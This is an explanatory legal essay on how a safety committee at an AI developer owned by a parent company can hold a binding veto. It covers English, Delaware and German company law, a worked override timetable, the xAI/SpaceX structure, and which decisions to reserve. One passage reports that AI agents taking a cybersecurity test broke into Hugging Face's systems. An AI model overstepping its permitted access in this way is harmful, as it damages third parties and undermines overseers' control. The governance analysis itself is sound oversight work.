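# Making safety decisions binding when an AI developer is a subsidiary

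## What makes a safety decision binding inside a corporate group

A corporate group is a set of companies under common control, usually with one company that owns the others. Many artificial intelligence (AI) developers belong to such groups. The law or a developer's own rules may require a safety sign-off, meaning an approval on safety grounds, before the developer trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. The people who give or refuse the sign-off often work for a company whose owner can replace them, rewrite their rules or tell someone else to go ahead. How far the owner may lawfully do this depends first on company law and then on AI law. For many of these companies, the relevant company law is that of England or Delaware, the US state where a large share of American companies incorporate.

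### Companies, boards and parents

A company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders even when it has only one. It owns its property, makes its own contracts and owes its own duties. The classic English authority is *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1896. Aron Salomon had moved his business into a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and family members held the other six. After the company went into liquidation, a judge held that it had only ever been Salomon's agent, so he had to indemnify it. The Lords disagreed, and considered Salomon's motives for setting up the company irrelevant. Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company existed in law, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it did not exist, it could not have been his agent.

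In *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited* (2013), Lord Sumption restated the UK Supreme Court's position that a company is legally separate from its shareholders. Even a sole shareholder does not own the company's property, and a parent does not have its subsidiary's documents in its "power" for disclosure in litigation merely because it owns and controls the group. By the same logic, if a statute forbids a developer to release a model without a safety assessment, and the developer is a subsidiary, the duty falls on the subsidiary, and the parent does not breach it by holding the shares. There are exceptions, most of them statutory. Competition law, for example, can treat several companies as one economic unit. A legislature that wants to bind the parent has to extend the duty to it in the statute.

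Shareholders do not run the company either. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the business or directs its management, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. (The certificate is the company's charter. The English equivalent, the articles of association, normally gives directors the same job.) The Open Casebook, a collection of law school teaching materials, warns beginners against the common belief that shareholders own and run the business. Shareholders mostly vote, above all on who the directors are.

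Under section 1159 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, *Meaning of “subsidiary” etc*, a company is a subsidiary if another company, its parent, holds a majority of its voting rights. It is also a subsidiary if the parent is a member of it and either can appoint or remove a majority of its board or controls a majority of the votes through an agreement with other members. A subsidiary's own subsidiaries are also subsidiaries of the parent. A wholly owned subsidiary has no members except the parent, the parent's other wholly owned subsidiaries and people acting for them. "Company" here includes any body corporate, so a foreign company or an incorporated foundation can also be a parent.

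The board of a wholly owned developer therefore has the legal power to refuse a release, but the parent has the votes to replace the board. If they disagree, Delaware's courts will seldom decide the dispute on its merits. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the courts presume in favour of directors who decide with care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out badly. This business judgment rule protects a board that gives up revenue to withhold a model, but it equally protects one that hears its safety committee's objections and releases the model anyway. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and in a wholly owned subsidiary the only stockholder is the parent. The firmest limit on directors is that they may not cause the corporation to break the law for profit, which is one reason a safety rule backed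 by statute is stronger than the same rule in a company policy.

### Tools that decide beforehand, and tools that allocate loss afterwards

A reserved matter is a listed decision that the board may not take without the consent of a named person or body, the veto holder. Founders and investors have long used such lists. In one Delaware case, a company needed its founder's approval before committing to a range of significant transactions. The court found this requirement, which was in a governance agreement, incompatible with section 141(a), but accepted that a commercial agreement might validly contain something similar. The validity of a veto can therefore depend on which kind of document contains it. A list of reserved matters becomes a safety instrument when it includes the release of a model above a stated level of capability and makes a safety committee the veto holder.

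The veto right is the power to refuse that consent. Venture investors in start-ups commonly get one over certain significant corporate actions as part of their preferred stock (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). A veto can only stop actions, so its holder can block a model's release but cannot make the developer pay for another round of testing or repair a fault that the tests found. A side agreement can also leave a veto with little effect. The founder in the Delaware case kept his approval right on paper, but he later bound himself to consent whenever the members of a board committee found an action to be in the corporation's best interests, which gave the committee the final decision on those questions.

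Veil-piercing is a court's decision to disregard a company's separate personality and hold its owner liable for the company's obligations. English courts almost never do it. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sumption confined it to cases where a person is already under a legal obligation, liability or restriction and deliberately evades it, or frustrates its enforcement, by interposing a company that he controls. It is not an abuse for an owner to rely on the fact that a liability belongs to the company; in Lord Sumption's words, "that is what incorporation is all about". A parent that sets up a developer in the ordinary way, and leaves it to carry the regulatory duties, has therefore not evaded an existing obligation. The doctrine can also support an injunction. In a 1933 case, a court granted one against a company that a former managing director had formed to get round his non-competition covenant,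 but he had made that covenant himself before the company existed.

Reserved matters and vetoes determine in advance who may act. Veil-piercing, like most liability rules, usually comes up after someone has suffered a loss and is looking for a party able to pay. The prospect of paying also affects what people do earlier, and there is some evidence of how much. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court considered when a parent must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, written from the winning side, reported the ruling as a limit on liability: the parent is not liable for the subsidiary's acts unless a court can pierce the veil, and is directly liable only if it operated the polluting facility itself. The government's chief environmental lawyer emphasized direct liability in *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (Schiffer, 1998), welcoming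 the decision as a reaffirmation that polluters should pay.

Parent companies seem to have read the ruling as the winning side did. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019) compared plants in parts of the United States where the ruling gave parents more protection than before with plants elsewhere. Emissions rose at subsidiaries' plants where protection had increased, but not at stand-alone plants without a parent. The study attributes the increase mainly to lower investment in abatement, not to higher production. A single decision about releasing a model is quite different from a factory's yearly emissions, which are measurable and come with a known kind of clean-up bill. Still, the finding is a good reason not to dismiss liability as irrelevant to safety decisions. Liability gives a parent a motive to listen to a safety committee, though it doesn't give the committee any power to stop the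 parent.

### Two directions of control

Safety bodies sit in two different places in a group, and the parent's ownership helps in one of them and hurts in the other.

A safety body may sit in the parent company and have the task of stopping the subsidiary, as OpenAI's safety committee does. Ownership then helps, because the parent's votes can back up the body's refusals. But the parent's board and managers may overrule the body, and it is distant from the developer. Because a committee of the parent is not the subsidiary's board, it needs a legal means of binding the subsidiary, such as a reserved matter in the subsidiary's charter. It also needs a written right to information, because ownership may not supply one.

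The safety body may instead belong to the subsidiary and have to withstand the parent. A safety committee would be in this position at DeepMind, which Google owns, or at xAI, whose holding company became part of a larger group on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The parent can use each of the powers that make it a parent under section 1159 to overrule the subsidiary's committee. This is the harder case, and it is harder still when the regulator cannot impose an order on the parent or cannot enforce one against it.

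### Four questions and a test case

A safety decision is binding if the parent cannot lawfully reverse or avoid it on its own, and if someone else can enforce it in time. It is advisory if the parent may lawfully disregard it, whatever the group calls it. Some decisions fall between the two because the parent has no right to ignore them, but nobody can enforce them before the model is released. These are not binding either. Four questions distinguish these three kinds of decision.

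1. Who decides?
2. Who can reverse the decision or change the rule?
3. Who can remove or starve the decider?
4. Who can enforce the decision, in which court, and before the act is done?

Suppose a parent, P, is incorporated abroad and owns all 100 shares of a developer, S. S has five directors and is inside the regulator's jurisdiction. S's three-member safety committee refuses to release a model that P wants released in 14 days. The case is most instructive if we assume the regulator cannot reach P, although foreign incorporation does not by itself put P out of reach.

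Whether a safety committee can block a release depends on the document that sets its mandate. Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would "review and recommend to the Board" a compliance framework, with periodic audits and an oversight structure to hold management to it. That description does not take the release decision away from the board. If S's committee has only such a mandate, its refusal is a recommendation, and three of the five directors can override it. The board cannot lawfully release without the committee's approval if S's charter makes release a reserved matter and names the committee as veto holder.

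P's ownership of all 100 shares matters for the second question. A charter provision protects the committee only while it remains in the charter, and if changing the charter takes only a shareholder vote, P can do it alone. S has no minority shareholders to object or sue. In a company with outside investors, the people who negotiated a reserved matter usually hold shares and have an interest in defending it. Nobody in S is in that position unless the design gives someone other than P a say over changes to the rule. This is probably the easiest point to miss, because a veto looks the same in a wholly owned subsidiary's charter as in any other company's.

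P may not need to overturn the decision or change the rule. If it can put its own people into three of the five board seats, and the board appoints the committee, a new committee can approve the release within the fortnight. P can also weaken the existing committee by cutting its budget, moving its staff to other work, or delaying its test results, which is slower and harder to prove. Pressure on a decider doesn't always depend on legal rights. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back in his post and a new board was in place. A committee with a secure legal position can lose in the same way, and company law offers little help against that.

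Many arrangements fail on the fourth question. A judgment for damages two years later would come too late to stop a release on day 14, and if S publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which anyone can then copy and run), no court can get them back. The committee's side needs an injunction, a court order to do or refrain from doing something, within days. Lord Sumption observed in the UK Supreme Court that such an order may compel the controller of a company to use his control in a particular way, without piercing the veil, provided that the controller's own legal responsibility is engaged. So P has to owe an obligation of its own, for example because it signed an undertaking not to override the committee. An order against someone abroad may also be hard to enforce. In the same case, a judge had ordered a husband resident in Monaco to pay his wife £17.5 million, and the lump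 sum was still outstanding nearly nineteen months later. Lord Sumption acknowledged that even an order to transfer shares may not help when the shareholder and the company are both in places whose courts may not give direct effect to English orders.

If the parent is abroad but the subsidiary that would release the model is not, a court with jurisdiction over the subsidiary can order it not to release the model. An order against the subsidiary alone may be enough to hold the model back while the dispute is heard, even if no court can reach the parent. This works only if someone other than the parent has the right to ask for the order, the subsidiary's directors obey it, and the parent has no copy of the model that it could release through another company.

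## Establishing what the parent can already do

Anyone designing a veto for S, the developer in the test case, has to know what P could do without one. Company law gives parents powers by default, and a company's own documents may add to them or take some away. The place to start is S's charter, because many groups use charters that give the parent more power than the statute does.

### The powers of an English parent

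Many English private companies use the model articles that the government issued in 2008, often with changes. Model article 3 leaves management to the directors, but model article 4 lets the shareholders direct them, by special resolution, to take or refrain from a specified action. A special resolution needs 75% of the votes, which can be hard to reach in a company with several investors. P has all the votes, so it can order S's board to release the AI model. A direction under article 4 cannot invalidate anything the directors did before it, so if the board has already made a binding contract with an outside testing body to hold the AI model back, that contract remains valid.

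P has to give the order in the right form. In *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co v Cuninghame* (1906), a simple majority of shareholders voted to sell the company's business, but the directors thought the sale unwise. The Court of Appeal refused to make the directors carry it out, because the articles required a larger majority. A request from P's head of product therefore doesn't bind S's board. However, a sole shareholder can decide informally, under the rule in *Re Duomatic* (1969), if whoever speaks for it has authority. S's directors would be wise to ask for a signed resolution before treating a message from P as an order.

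Section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders remove a director by ordinary resolution, which needs only a simple majority, whatever the director's contract says. They must vote at a meeting, and the company must normally have 28 days' notice of the proposal. The director may speak at the meeting and have written objections circulated to the shareholders, but these rights give little protection when P is the only shareholder. Appointing directors is easier because the model articles allow it by ordinary resolution without a meeting, so P can add directors until they outvote the old board.

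Section 21 lets the members amend the articles by special resolution. P can use it to delete a clause that restricts it, or to give itself a power to dismiss directors by letter, which section 168 permits alongside the statutory procedure. Only entrenchment or a special share would prevent this, and either would have to be in place beforehand.

### Delaware and Germany

Delaware has no equivalent of model article 4. Because section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law leaves management to the board by default, P cannot order the directors of a Delaware subsidiary to release a model, but it can dismiss them. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The main exception is a board with staggered terms, whose members can be removed only for cause unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.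 Unless the certificate forbids it, section 228 lets stockholders act by signing a written consent, without a meeting, prior notice or a vote, so a parent can replace an entire board with one document.

P has slightly less power over a Delaware charter than over English articles. Under section 242, the board must adopt the amendment and declare it advisable before the stockholders vote on it. A board that supports its safety committee can decline to propose the change, which forces P to replace the board first. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, a company's secondary rules, without the board, so a committee that exists only in the bylaws is easier to abolish.

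In Germany, the parent's powers depend on the type of subsidiary. Shareholders of a GmbH, the usual private company, can pass resolutions instructing its managing directors on almost any matter, and the directors must comply unless the instruction is unlawful. The management board of an AG, or stock corporation, runs the company independently, and even a sole shareholder cannot instruct it. The parent gains the power to instruct the board if it and the AG sign a domination agreement, which needs approval by three quarters of the capital represented at the shareholders' meeting and an entry in the commercial register. The parent may then give instructions that harm the AG if they serve the group's interests, but it must cover the AG's annual losses in return.

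Section 308 of the German Stock Corporation Act lets a parent override the AG's supervisory board, so nobody can rely on that board's veto to block a release. If the board withholds a consent that the transaction needs, the parent can repeat its instruction, and the management board no longer needs the consent. If the parent has its own supervisory board, that board must approve the repeated instruction, which makes it the last internal check.

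### What the subsidiary's directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an English company owe their duties to that company, even if the parent chose them. Section 171 requires them to follow its constitution and use their powers only for proper purposes. Section 172 requires them to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. S's only member is P. Directors must also have regard to the long term, employees, the community and the company's reputation, among other things. These factors let them weigh the harm a dangerous model could do to outsiders, but outsiders have no claim under the section.

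Section 173 adds a duty to exercise independent judgment. S's directors may not simply do what P tells them, unless they are following S's constitution or an agreement that S has properly made. The exception for agreements is useful to a designer because it lets a board commit by contract to accepting a safety committee's refusal. In *Charterbridge Corporation v Lloyds Bank* (1970), the High Court held that directors in a group must consider their own company's interests. If they do not, the court asks whether an intelligent and honest director could reasonably have believed that the transaction would benefit that company.

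P does not owe S these duties merely because it gives the orders. The general duties can extend to shadow directors, people on whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to act. Under section 251(3), however, a corporate parent is not a shadow director for the purposes of those duties just because its subsidiary's board habitually follows its instructions. The exception doesn't mention individuals, so an executive of P who personally directs S's board runs a greater risk of being treated as a shadow director. In *Re Hydrodam (Corby)* (1994), however, the High Court declined to treat a parent's directors as shadow directors of a subsidiary just because they sat on the parent's board.

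Delaware law is more direct about whose interests count. In *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988), Panhandle was about to distribute the shares of its wholly owned subsidiary, Anadarko, to Panhandle's stockholders. Before it did, Anadarko's board approved contract changes that favoured Panhandle. The newly independent Anadarko sued, arguing that the board had owed duties to its future stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, holding that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. S's directors therefore cannot justify refusing a release by citing an interest of S that conflicts with P's, though they can still argue that the release would be bad for P.

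A Delaware public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose certificate names one or more public benefits. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. If S's certificate named the safe development of AI, its directors would have a much better answer if the parent relied on *Anadarko*, although courts have rarely had to decide how the balancing duty fits with *Anadarko* in a wholly owned subsidiary. OpenAI's certificate goes further. On safety questions, it makes the mission the directors' only consideration.

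Public benefit status does more to free directors to refuse the parent than to help outsiders make them refuse. Under section 365 of the General Corporation Law, a director satisfies the balancing duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The company's public benefit purpose does not give directors a duty to the public. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they normally need at least 2% of the shares, so in a wholly owned subsidiary only the parent could sue. Since 2020, stockholders have also been able to drop the status by an ordinary majority of the votes, once the board has proposed it. In English law, section 172(2) similarly lets a company adopt purposes other than its members' benefit, and P could remove those purposes by special resolution.

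### Refusing an unsafe instruction

Whether S's directors may refuse depends on whether the release would be unlawful or only unsafe. If a statute forbids the release without a safety sign-off, they may and should refuse in both jurisdictions, because a shareholder resolution cannot authorize a company to break the law. The Court of Chancery reaffirmed Delaware's ban on breaking the law for profit in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a coal company's safety violations.

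Directors have less room to refuse a release that is lawful but dangerous. If P only requests the release, English directors must judge it for themselves, and they can refuse in good faith because they expect the model to cause claims, bans or lost customers. But once P orders the release by special resolution under model article 4, the order becomes part of the constitution, which section 171 requires them to follow. Their lawful choices are then largely to comply or resign. In Delaware, P can't issue such an order, so directors can refuse until P removes them. Their duty to serve P's interests hardly obliges them to release a model that they honestly think would ruin P.

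English law gives directors a further but narrow ground for refusal. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests when they know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or bordering on insolvency, or that an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. P cannot ratify a breach of that duty. A developer with few assets could easily owe more after a serious accident than it could pay. But the court held that a real risk of insolvency is not enough, so a small chance of a catastrophe would rarely trigger the duty.

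Directors who refuse will probably lose their seats. Section 168 preserves any claim to compensation under their contracts, and those who are also employees may be protected as whistleblowers. An employment tribunal can award money or order re-employment, but it can't put anyone back on the board. Still, a refusal may delay P by a few days, and it leaves minutes that a regulator or court can read later. A refusal would be more valuable if S's directors had a duty to report it at once to somebody outside the group.

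Directors who give in to P face little risk from company law. The claim for breach of duty belongs to S, which P controls, and P can normally ratify the breach as S's only member. P's own shareholders can sometimes sue on S's behalf (a multiple or double derivative claim), but they would have to be willing to, and they would usually sue only after the release.

### The parent board's duty to monitor

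P's directors also have duties, which they owe to P. In Delaware these include a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after *In re Caremark* (1996), a Court of Chancery decision approving the settlement of a case about a healthcare company's illegal payments. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important compliance information to the board, and then pay attention to that information. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or set one up but consciously fail to monitor it.

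For decades claimants seldom got past a motion to dismiss. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made that somewhat easier where the risk is central to the business. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no process requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only food, and let the case proceed. Management had dealt with food safety, but the board had made no effort of its own to oversee it.

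The Boeing litigation applied this to a complex technology. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue the claim that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The settlement included $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and changes to the board's oversight of safety. By analogy, the board of a group that earns much of its money from frontier models should receive the models' test results directly and have a committee responsible for reading them.

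A board almost certainly satisfies *Caremark* if it receives a safety committee's objections, discusses them, records its reasons and approves the release anyway, because the duty concerns information and good faith. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery also declined to extend the duty to ordinary misjudgments of business risk, so it is most useful where a statute makes a safety failure a breach of law. Shareholders bring *Caremark* claims after the loss, and the damages go to the company.

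English directors have a comparable obligation under section 174, the duty of care. After a trader in Singapore brought down Barings bank, the High Court disqualified former Barings directors for failing to supervise a group subsidiary. If a parent is incorporated elsewhere, its home law determines what duties apply. If P's home law imposes no duty to monitor, S's directors and regulator cannot use English or Delaware company law to create one.

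### From Elon Musk to the developer of Grok

xAI, which built the chatbot Grok, is a good practice case, although neither English nor Delaware law governs it. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business registry, records that X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the Delaware form. It had to obtain an outside assessment of its social and environmental impact every year and publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes state records showing that xAI gave up the status in May 2024. When SpaceX acquired xAI's holding company in February 2026, there was no longer a public benefit duty for a new owner to remove.

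Shareholders control SpaceX, a Texas corporation, by electing its board. Under SpaceX's prospectus of June 2026, each Class A share has one vote, each Class B share has ten, and the Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk can therefore choose that majority as long as he has most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he has most of the votes of both classes together. He held 85.1% of the voting power before the company went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares in mid-October, so the Class B shares are 39% of the stock and carry about 87% of the votes.

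Musk was also SpaceX's chief executive and chairman at the time of the prospectus. In it, SpaceX described itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and said it would rely on the resulting exemptions, including one from the requirement that most directors be independent. A safety committee at the developer would therefore face a parent whose board, management and shareholder vote can all be controlled by one person. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype* reported that SpaceX and Tesla have formed committees of independent directors to examine a merger, which could change the parent or who controls it.

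The developer's legal form is harder to follow because its name has changed repeatedly. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, effective 10 April, named X.AI LLC, a Nevada limited liability company, as the contracting party. On 6 May Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", as quoted in Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). Six days later, X.AI LLC was still the contracting party in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses. The business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October Musk promised to rename it SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

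By 27 October, Grok's provider was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, also a Nevada company. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) describes it as Grok's developer. So SpaceX was still providing Grok through a separate company nearly six months after Musk announced that there would no longer be one. The terms don't make clear whether this is X.AI LLC under a new name or a different company. The difference would matter a great deal to a veto holder, because a company keeps its contracts and constitutional rules when it changes its name, but a veto in its documents would not automatically carry over if the business moved to a new company.

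An LLC may also have no board to replace. Under Nevada law, the members manage it unless its articles of organization or operating agreement provide otherwise, and the operating agreement can remove most of the duties that managers would owe. If SpaceX is the only member, directly or through companies it wholly owns, it could make the release decision itself without dismissing anyone. One would need to read the operating agreement to know whether SpaceX has done so.

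SpaceX's directors could hardly claim to be unaware of the risks. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) summarized the company's warnings about its exposure, through xAI, to the EU's AI Act and to the frontier AI laws of California and New York. According to figures published by IBTimes UK, the AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In Delaware, that would be a strong argument that AI safety is critical to the business. But SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf.

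### How many days P needs

P wants the model released within 14 days, and three of S's five directors support the committee's refusal. If S is an English company and P tries to remove those three under section 168, the board can delay the vote past P's deadline. The directors have 21 days to call the meeting P demands and can set it for up to 28 days after they send the notice, for a total of 49 days. If they don't call a meeting, P can call one itself after day 21 and, as the only member, agree to short notice, but that is still a week after its deadline.

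P would do better to keep the old directors and appoint six more, which it can do by signing a decision as sole member. Its appointees would then hold six of the 11 board votes. If the articles cap the board at five, P can amend them the same day. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity with Companies House before they act, but P can arrange this in advance. Any director can then call a board meeting on reasonable notice, and the majority can dissolve the committee or appoint new members to it. The timetable below assumes that the board created the committee and that none of the articles are entrenched.

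| Step | English S, model articles | Delaware S, default rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a board majority | P appoints six extra directors: day 1 | P removes the directors and elects new ones by written consent: day 1 |
| Delete a reserved matter from the charter, if there is one | P signs a special resolution: day 1 | New board proposes the change, P consents, S files it with the state: days 2–3 |
| Replace or dissolve the committee | Board meeting on reasonable notice: days 2–3 | Board meeting, or unanimous written consent of the new directors: days 1–2 |
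| Approve the release | Same meeting: days 2–3 | Same meeting, or after the filing: days 1–3 |

These are estimates of the legal minimum, and finding six people willing to serve could take longer than the paperwork. New directors who approve a release without reading the committee's file would risk breaching their duty of care, though any claim against them would belong to the company, which P controls. P would still meet its deadline with a week for recruitment and reading. The public may learn of the change only afterwards, because an English company has 14 days to notify Companies House of new directors.

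## Deciding what the veto covers and how it is triggered

P can override S's board within days, so S's safety committee needs its own power over important decisions. Joint ventures offer a model because their minority shareholders have a similar problem. If the larger party appoints most of the directors, or a chairman with a casting vote, the smaller party is likely to want a veto on fundamental matters, according to LegalGuide.ie.

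### How ordinary lists work

According to the legal glossary entry *Reserved matters definition*, reserved matters are a contractual tool that neither statute nor case law defines, so the parties largely choose what goes on the list. Typical entries are the budget, new shares, dividends, borrowing, major capital expenditure and acquisitions. The parties also choose what consent each entry needs. Foot Anstey's *Joint Ventures* gives two examples, a 75% or 80% vote and a veto for a particular party. Because P has all the votes in S, a percentage threshold would be useless there, so S's list has to name the committee as the party whose consent is needed.

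Investors often define the entries by amounts of money. A company might need consent to borrow above a set sum, but not for spending in a budget that the investors have already approved (Zegal describes both devices). Anyone can tell whether a loan exceeds £1 million. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* explains that in many American start-ups, an act without the required consent is void from the beginning. This remedy works well for an unauthorized share issue, but poorly for an unauthorized model release once strangers have downloaded the weights.

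Long lists of reserved decisions also cause delays. Singapore Law Watch warns that companies lose time chasing signatures from shareholders who don't respond. A committee of three can't review every product change, so S should reserve only a few decisions.

### Six decisions to reserve

A large training run belongs on the list because a model can become dangerous before anyone decides to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. S can count a run's computing operations in advance, so it is easy to specify when S must ask for approval. But the count is a crude guide to danger, because engineers can split a run or add a lot of capability with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts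 tasks and is rewarded for success. S should therefore add related runs together and set a separate limit for reinforcement learning.

The entry should cover resuming a run as well as starting one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. If S's list mentioned only starting a run, P could argue that the committee's original consent covered the restart.

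The veto should cover internal use, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's pause followed an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A veto only on release would not have applied, because nobody was releasing a model. OpenAI has since required an alignment evaluation before broader internal use of Astra, its most capable model at the time, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases. Staff may use a model thousands of times a day, so S's committee should approve categories of use rather than each use. Safety tests in a secure environment need an exemption, because otherwise the committee would have to approve them before it had any evidence.

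The veto should obviously cover external release, which often happens in stages. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers first and to more users later. If S's committee approved access for the first tester, P could claim that it had approved the whole release. Each consent should therefore specify the model version, the audience and the safeguards. This means more requests for consent, though the committee can approve several stages at once and set a test result that S must reach before each.

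Copying the weights to someone else is the hardest act to undo. The veto's entry for copying must include copies to P and its affiliates, because a parent with its own copy no longer needs S. Copies between S's own secured servers can be exempt. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people to authorize access to its weights (Anthropic 2026). If S had a similar rule and one of the authorizers sat on the committee, engineers could not easily transfer the weights without the committee, even if P told them to.

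The committee also needs a say over the safety framework, which sets the developer's thresholds and required safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company removed that language in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board approves changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing the board. The Trust therefore has no veto over them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. At that stage a developer knows the most about whether its thresholds make sense, but it also has the most to gain from loosening them.

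However, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, partly to correct the wording, and a committee would not want to vote on typing errors. S's committee could consent in advance to corrections, provided that it decides what counts as a correction. For example, in July Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated AI research would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but the overall pace stayed constant. Readers would disagree about whether this clarified the threshold or raised it.

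The last entry is the dismissal of the safety lead, on whom the committee depends for evidence. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions, so a more compliant successor could approve what the previous officer had refused. But a committee might protect a lead who is incompetent or guilty of misconduct, so S should be free to suspend the lead on full pay while a deputy whom the committee accepts takes over.

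### A threshold or the committee's judgement

With a capability threshold, both sides know beforehand when the veto applies, and a court can check whether the threshold was met. But good thresholds are hard to write. A model meets one version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Lawyers could dispute what "many" and "hardened" mean.

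The evidence may also be inconclusive. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. A veto that covered only models proven to meet the threshold would not have applied to Astra during the 25 days in between. OpenAI treated the doubt as enough reason to pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and S should write the same rule into its clause.

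Thresholds can also discourage a developer from finding out whether its models have crossed them. Williams and Freund report an argument for Anthropic's rewrite that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing it led to costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

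If the veto depends on the committee's judgement instead, the committee can respond to dangers that nobody listed, and engineers have no threshold to stay just below. P may complain that the committee's decisions are arbitrary. English courts generally let a party decide how to use a discretion that a contract gives it, but since *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) they have been more willing to examine whether that party reasoned rationally and in good faith. Written reasons would help the committee show that it did.

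S can use both. It should have to ask the committee before certain simple acts, such as giving an outsider access. The committee should then use its judgement to decide, and a capability threshold can set the minimum evidence it must see before it agrees.

The veto should not be limited to releases that raise a "material safety issue". Net Lawman warns that qualifications such as "material" are subjective and may be difficult to enforce. Suppose a test shows that S's model helps attackers break into company networks. P's lawyers reply that a filter stops most such requests, so the remaining risk is not material, and that cybersecurity isn't "safety". The second argument has some basis, since Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, although OpenAI has one. The committee then has to prove that the veto applies before using it, and S's board may release the model in the meantime.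 If every release needs the committee's consent, nobody has to decide first whether a risk is material or whether it counts as a safety issue.

### Consent, silence and deadlines

Requiring the committee's prior consent makes S wait even when the model is harmless, but it is the only sensible rule for acts that nobody can undo. A power to halt lets work continue until the committee objects. It suits training and internal use, where new evidence appears every day, but the committee has to notice the problem in time. S needs both prior consent and a power to halt for those activities. A halt may have to come quickly. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority monitoring alert is false. A committee can hardly meet that fast, so any one member should be able to order a short halt.

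If the committee doesn't respond, refusal is the better default for S, because S can release a model late but can't take back one it released too early. Treating silence as approval would stop an idle committee from holding up the company, but P could then leave a seat vacant, send the committee thousands of pages just before Christmas, and wait for the model to be approved by default. Treating silence as refusal lets the committee block a model without explaining why, so the committee should have a deadline and a duty to give reasons, which reduce the risk of abuse.

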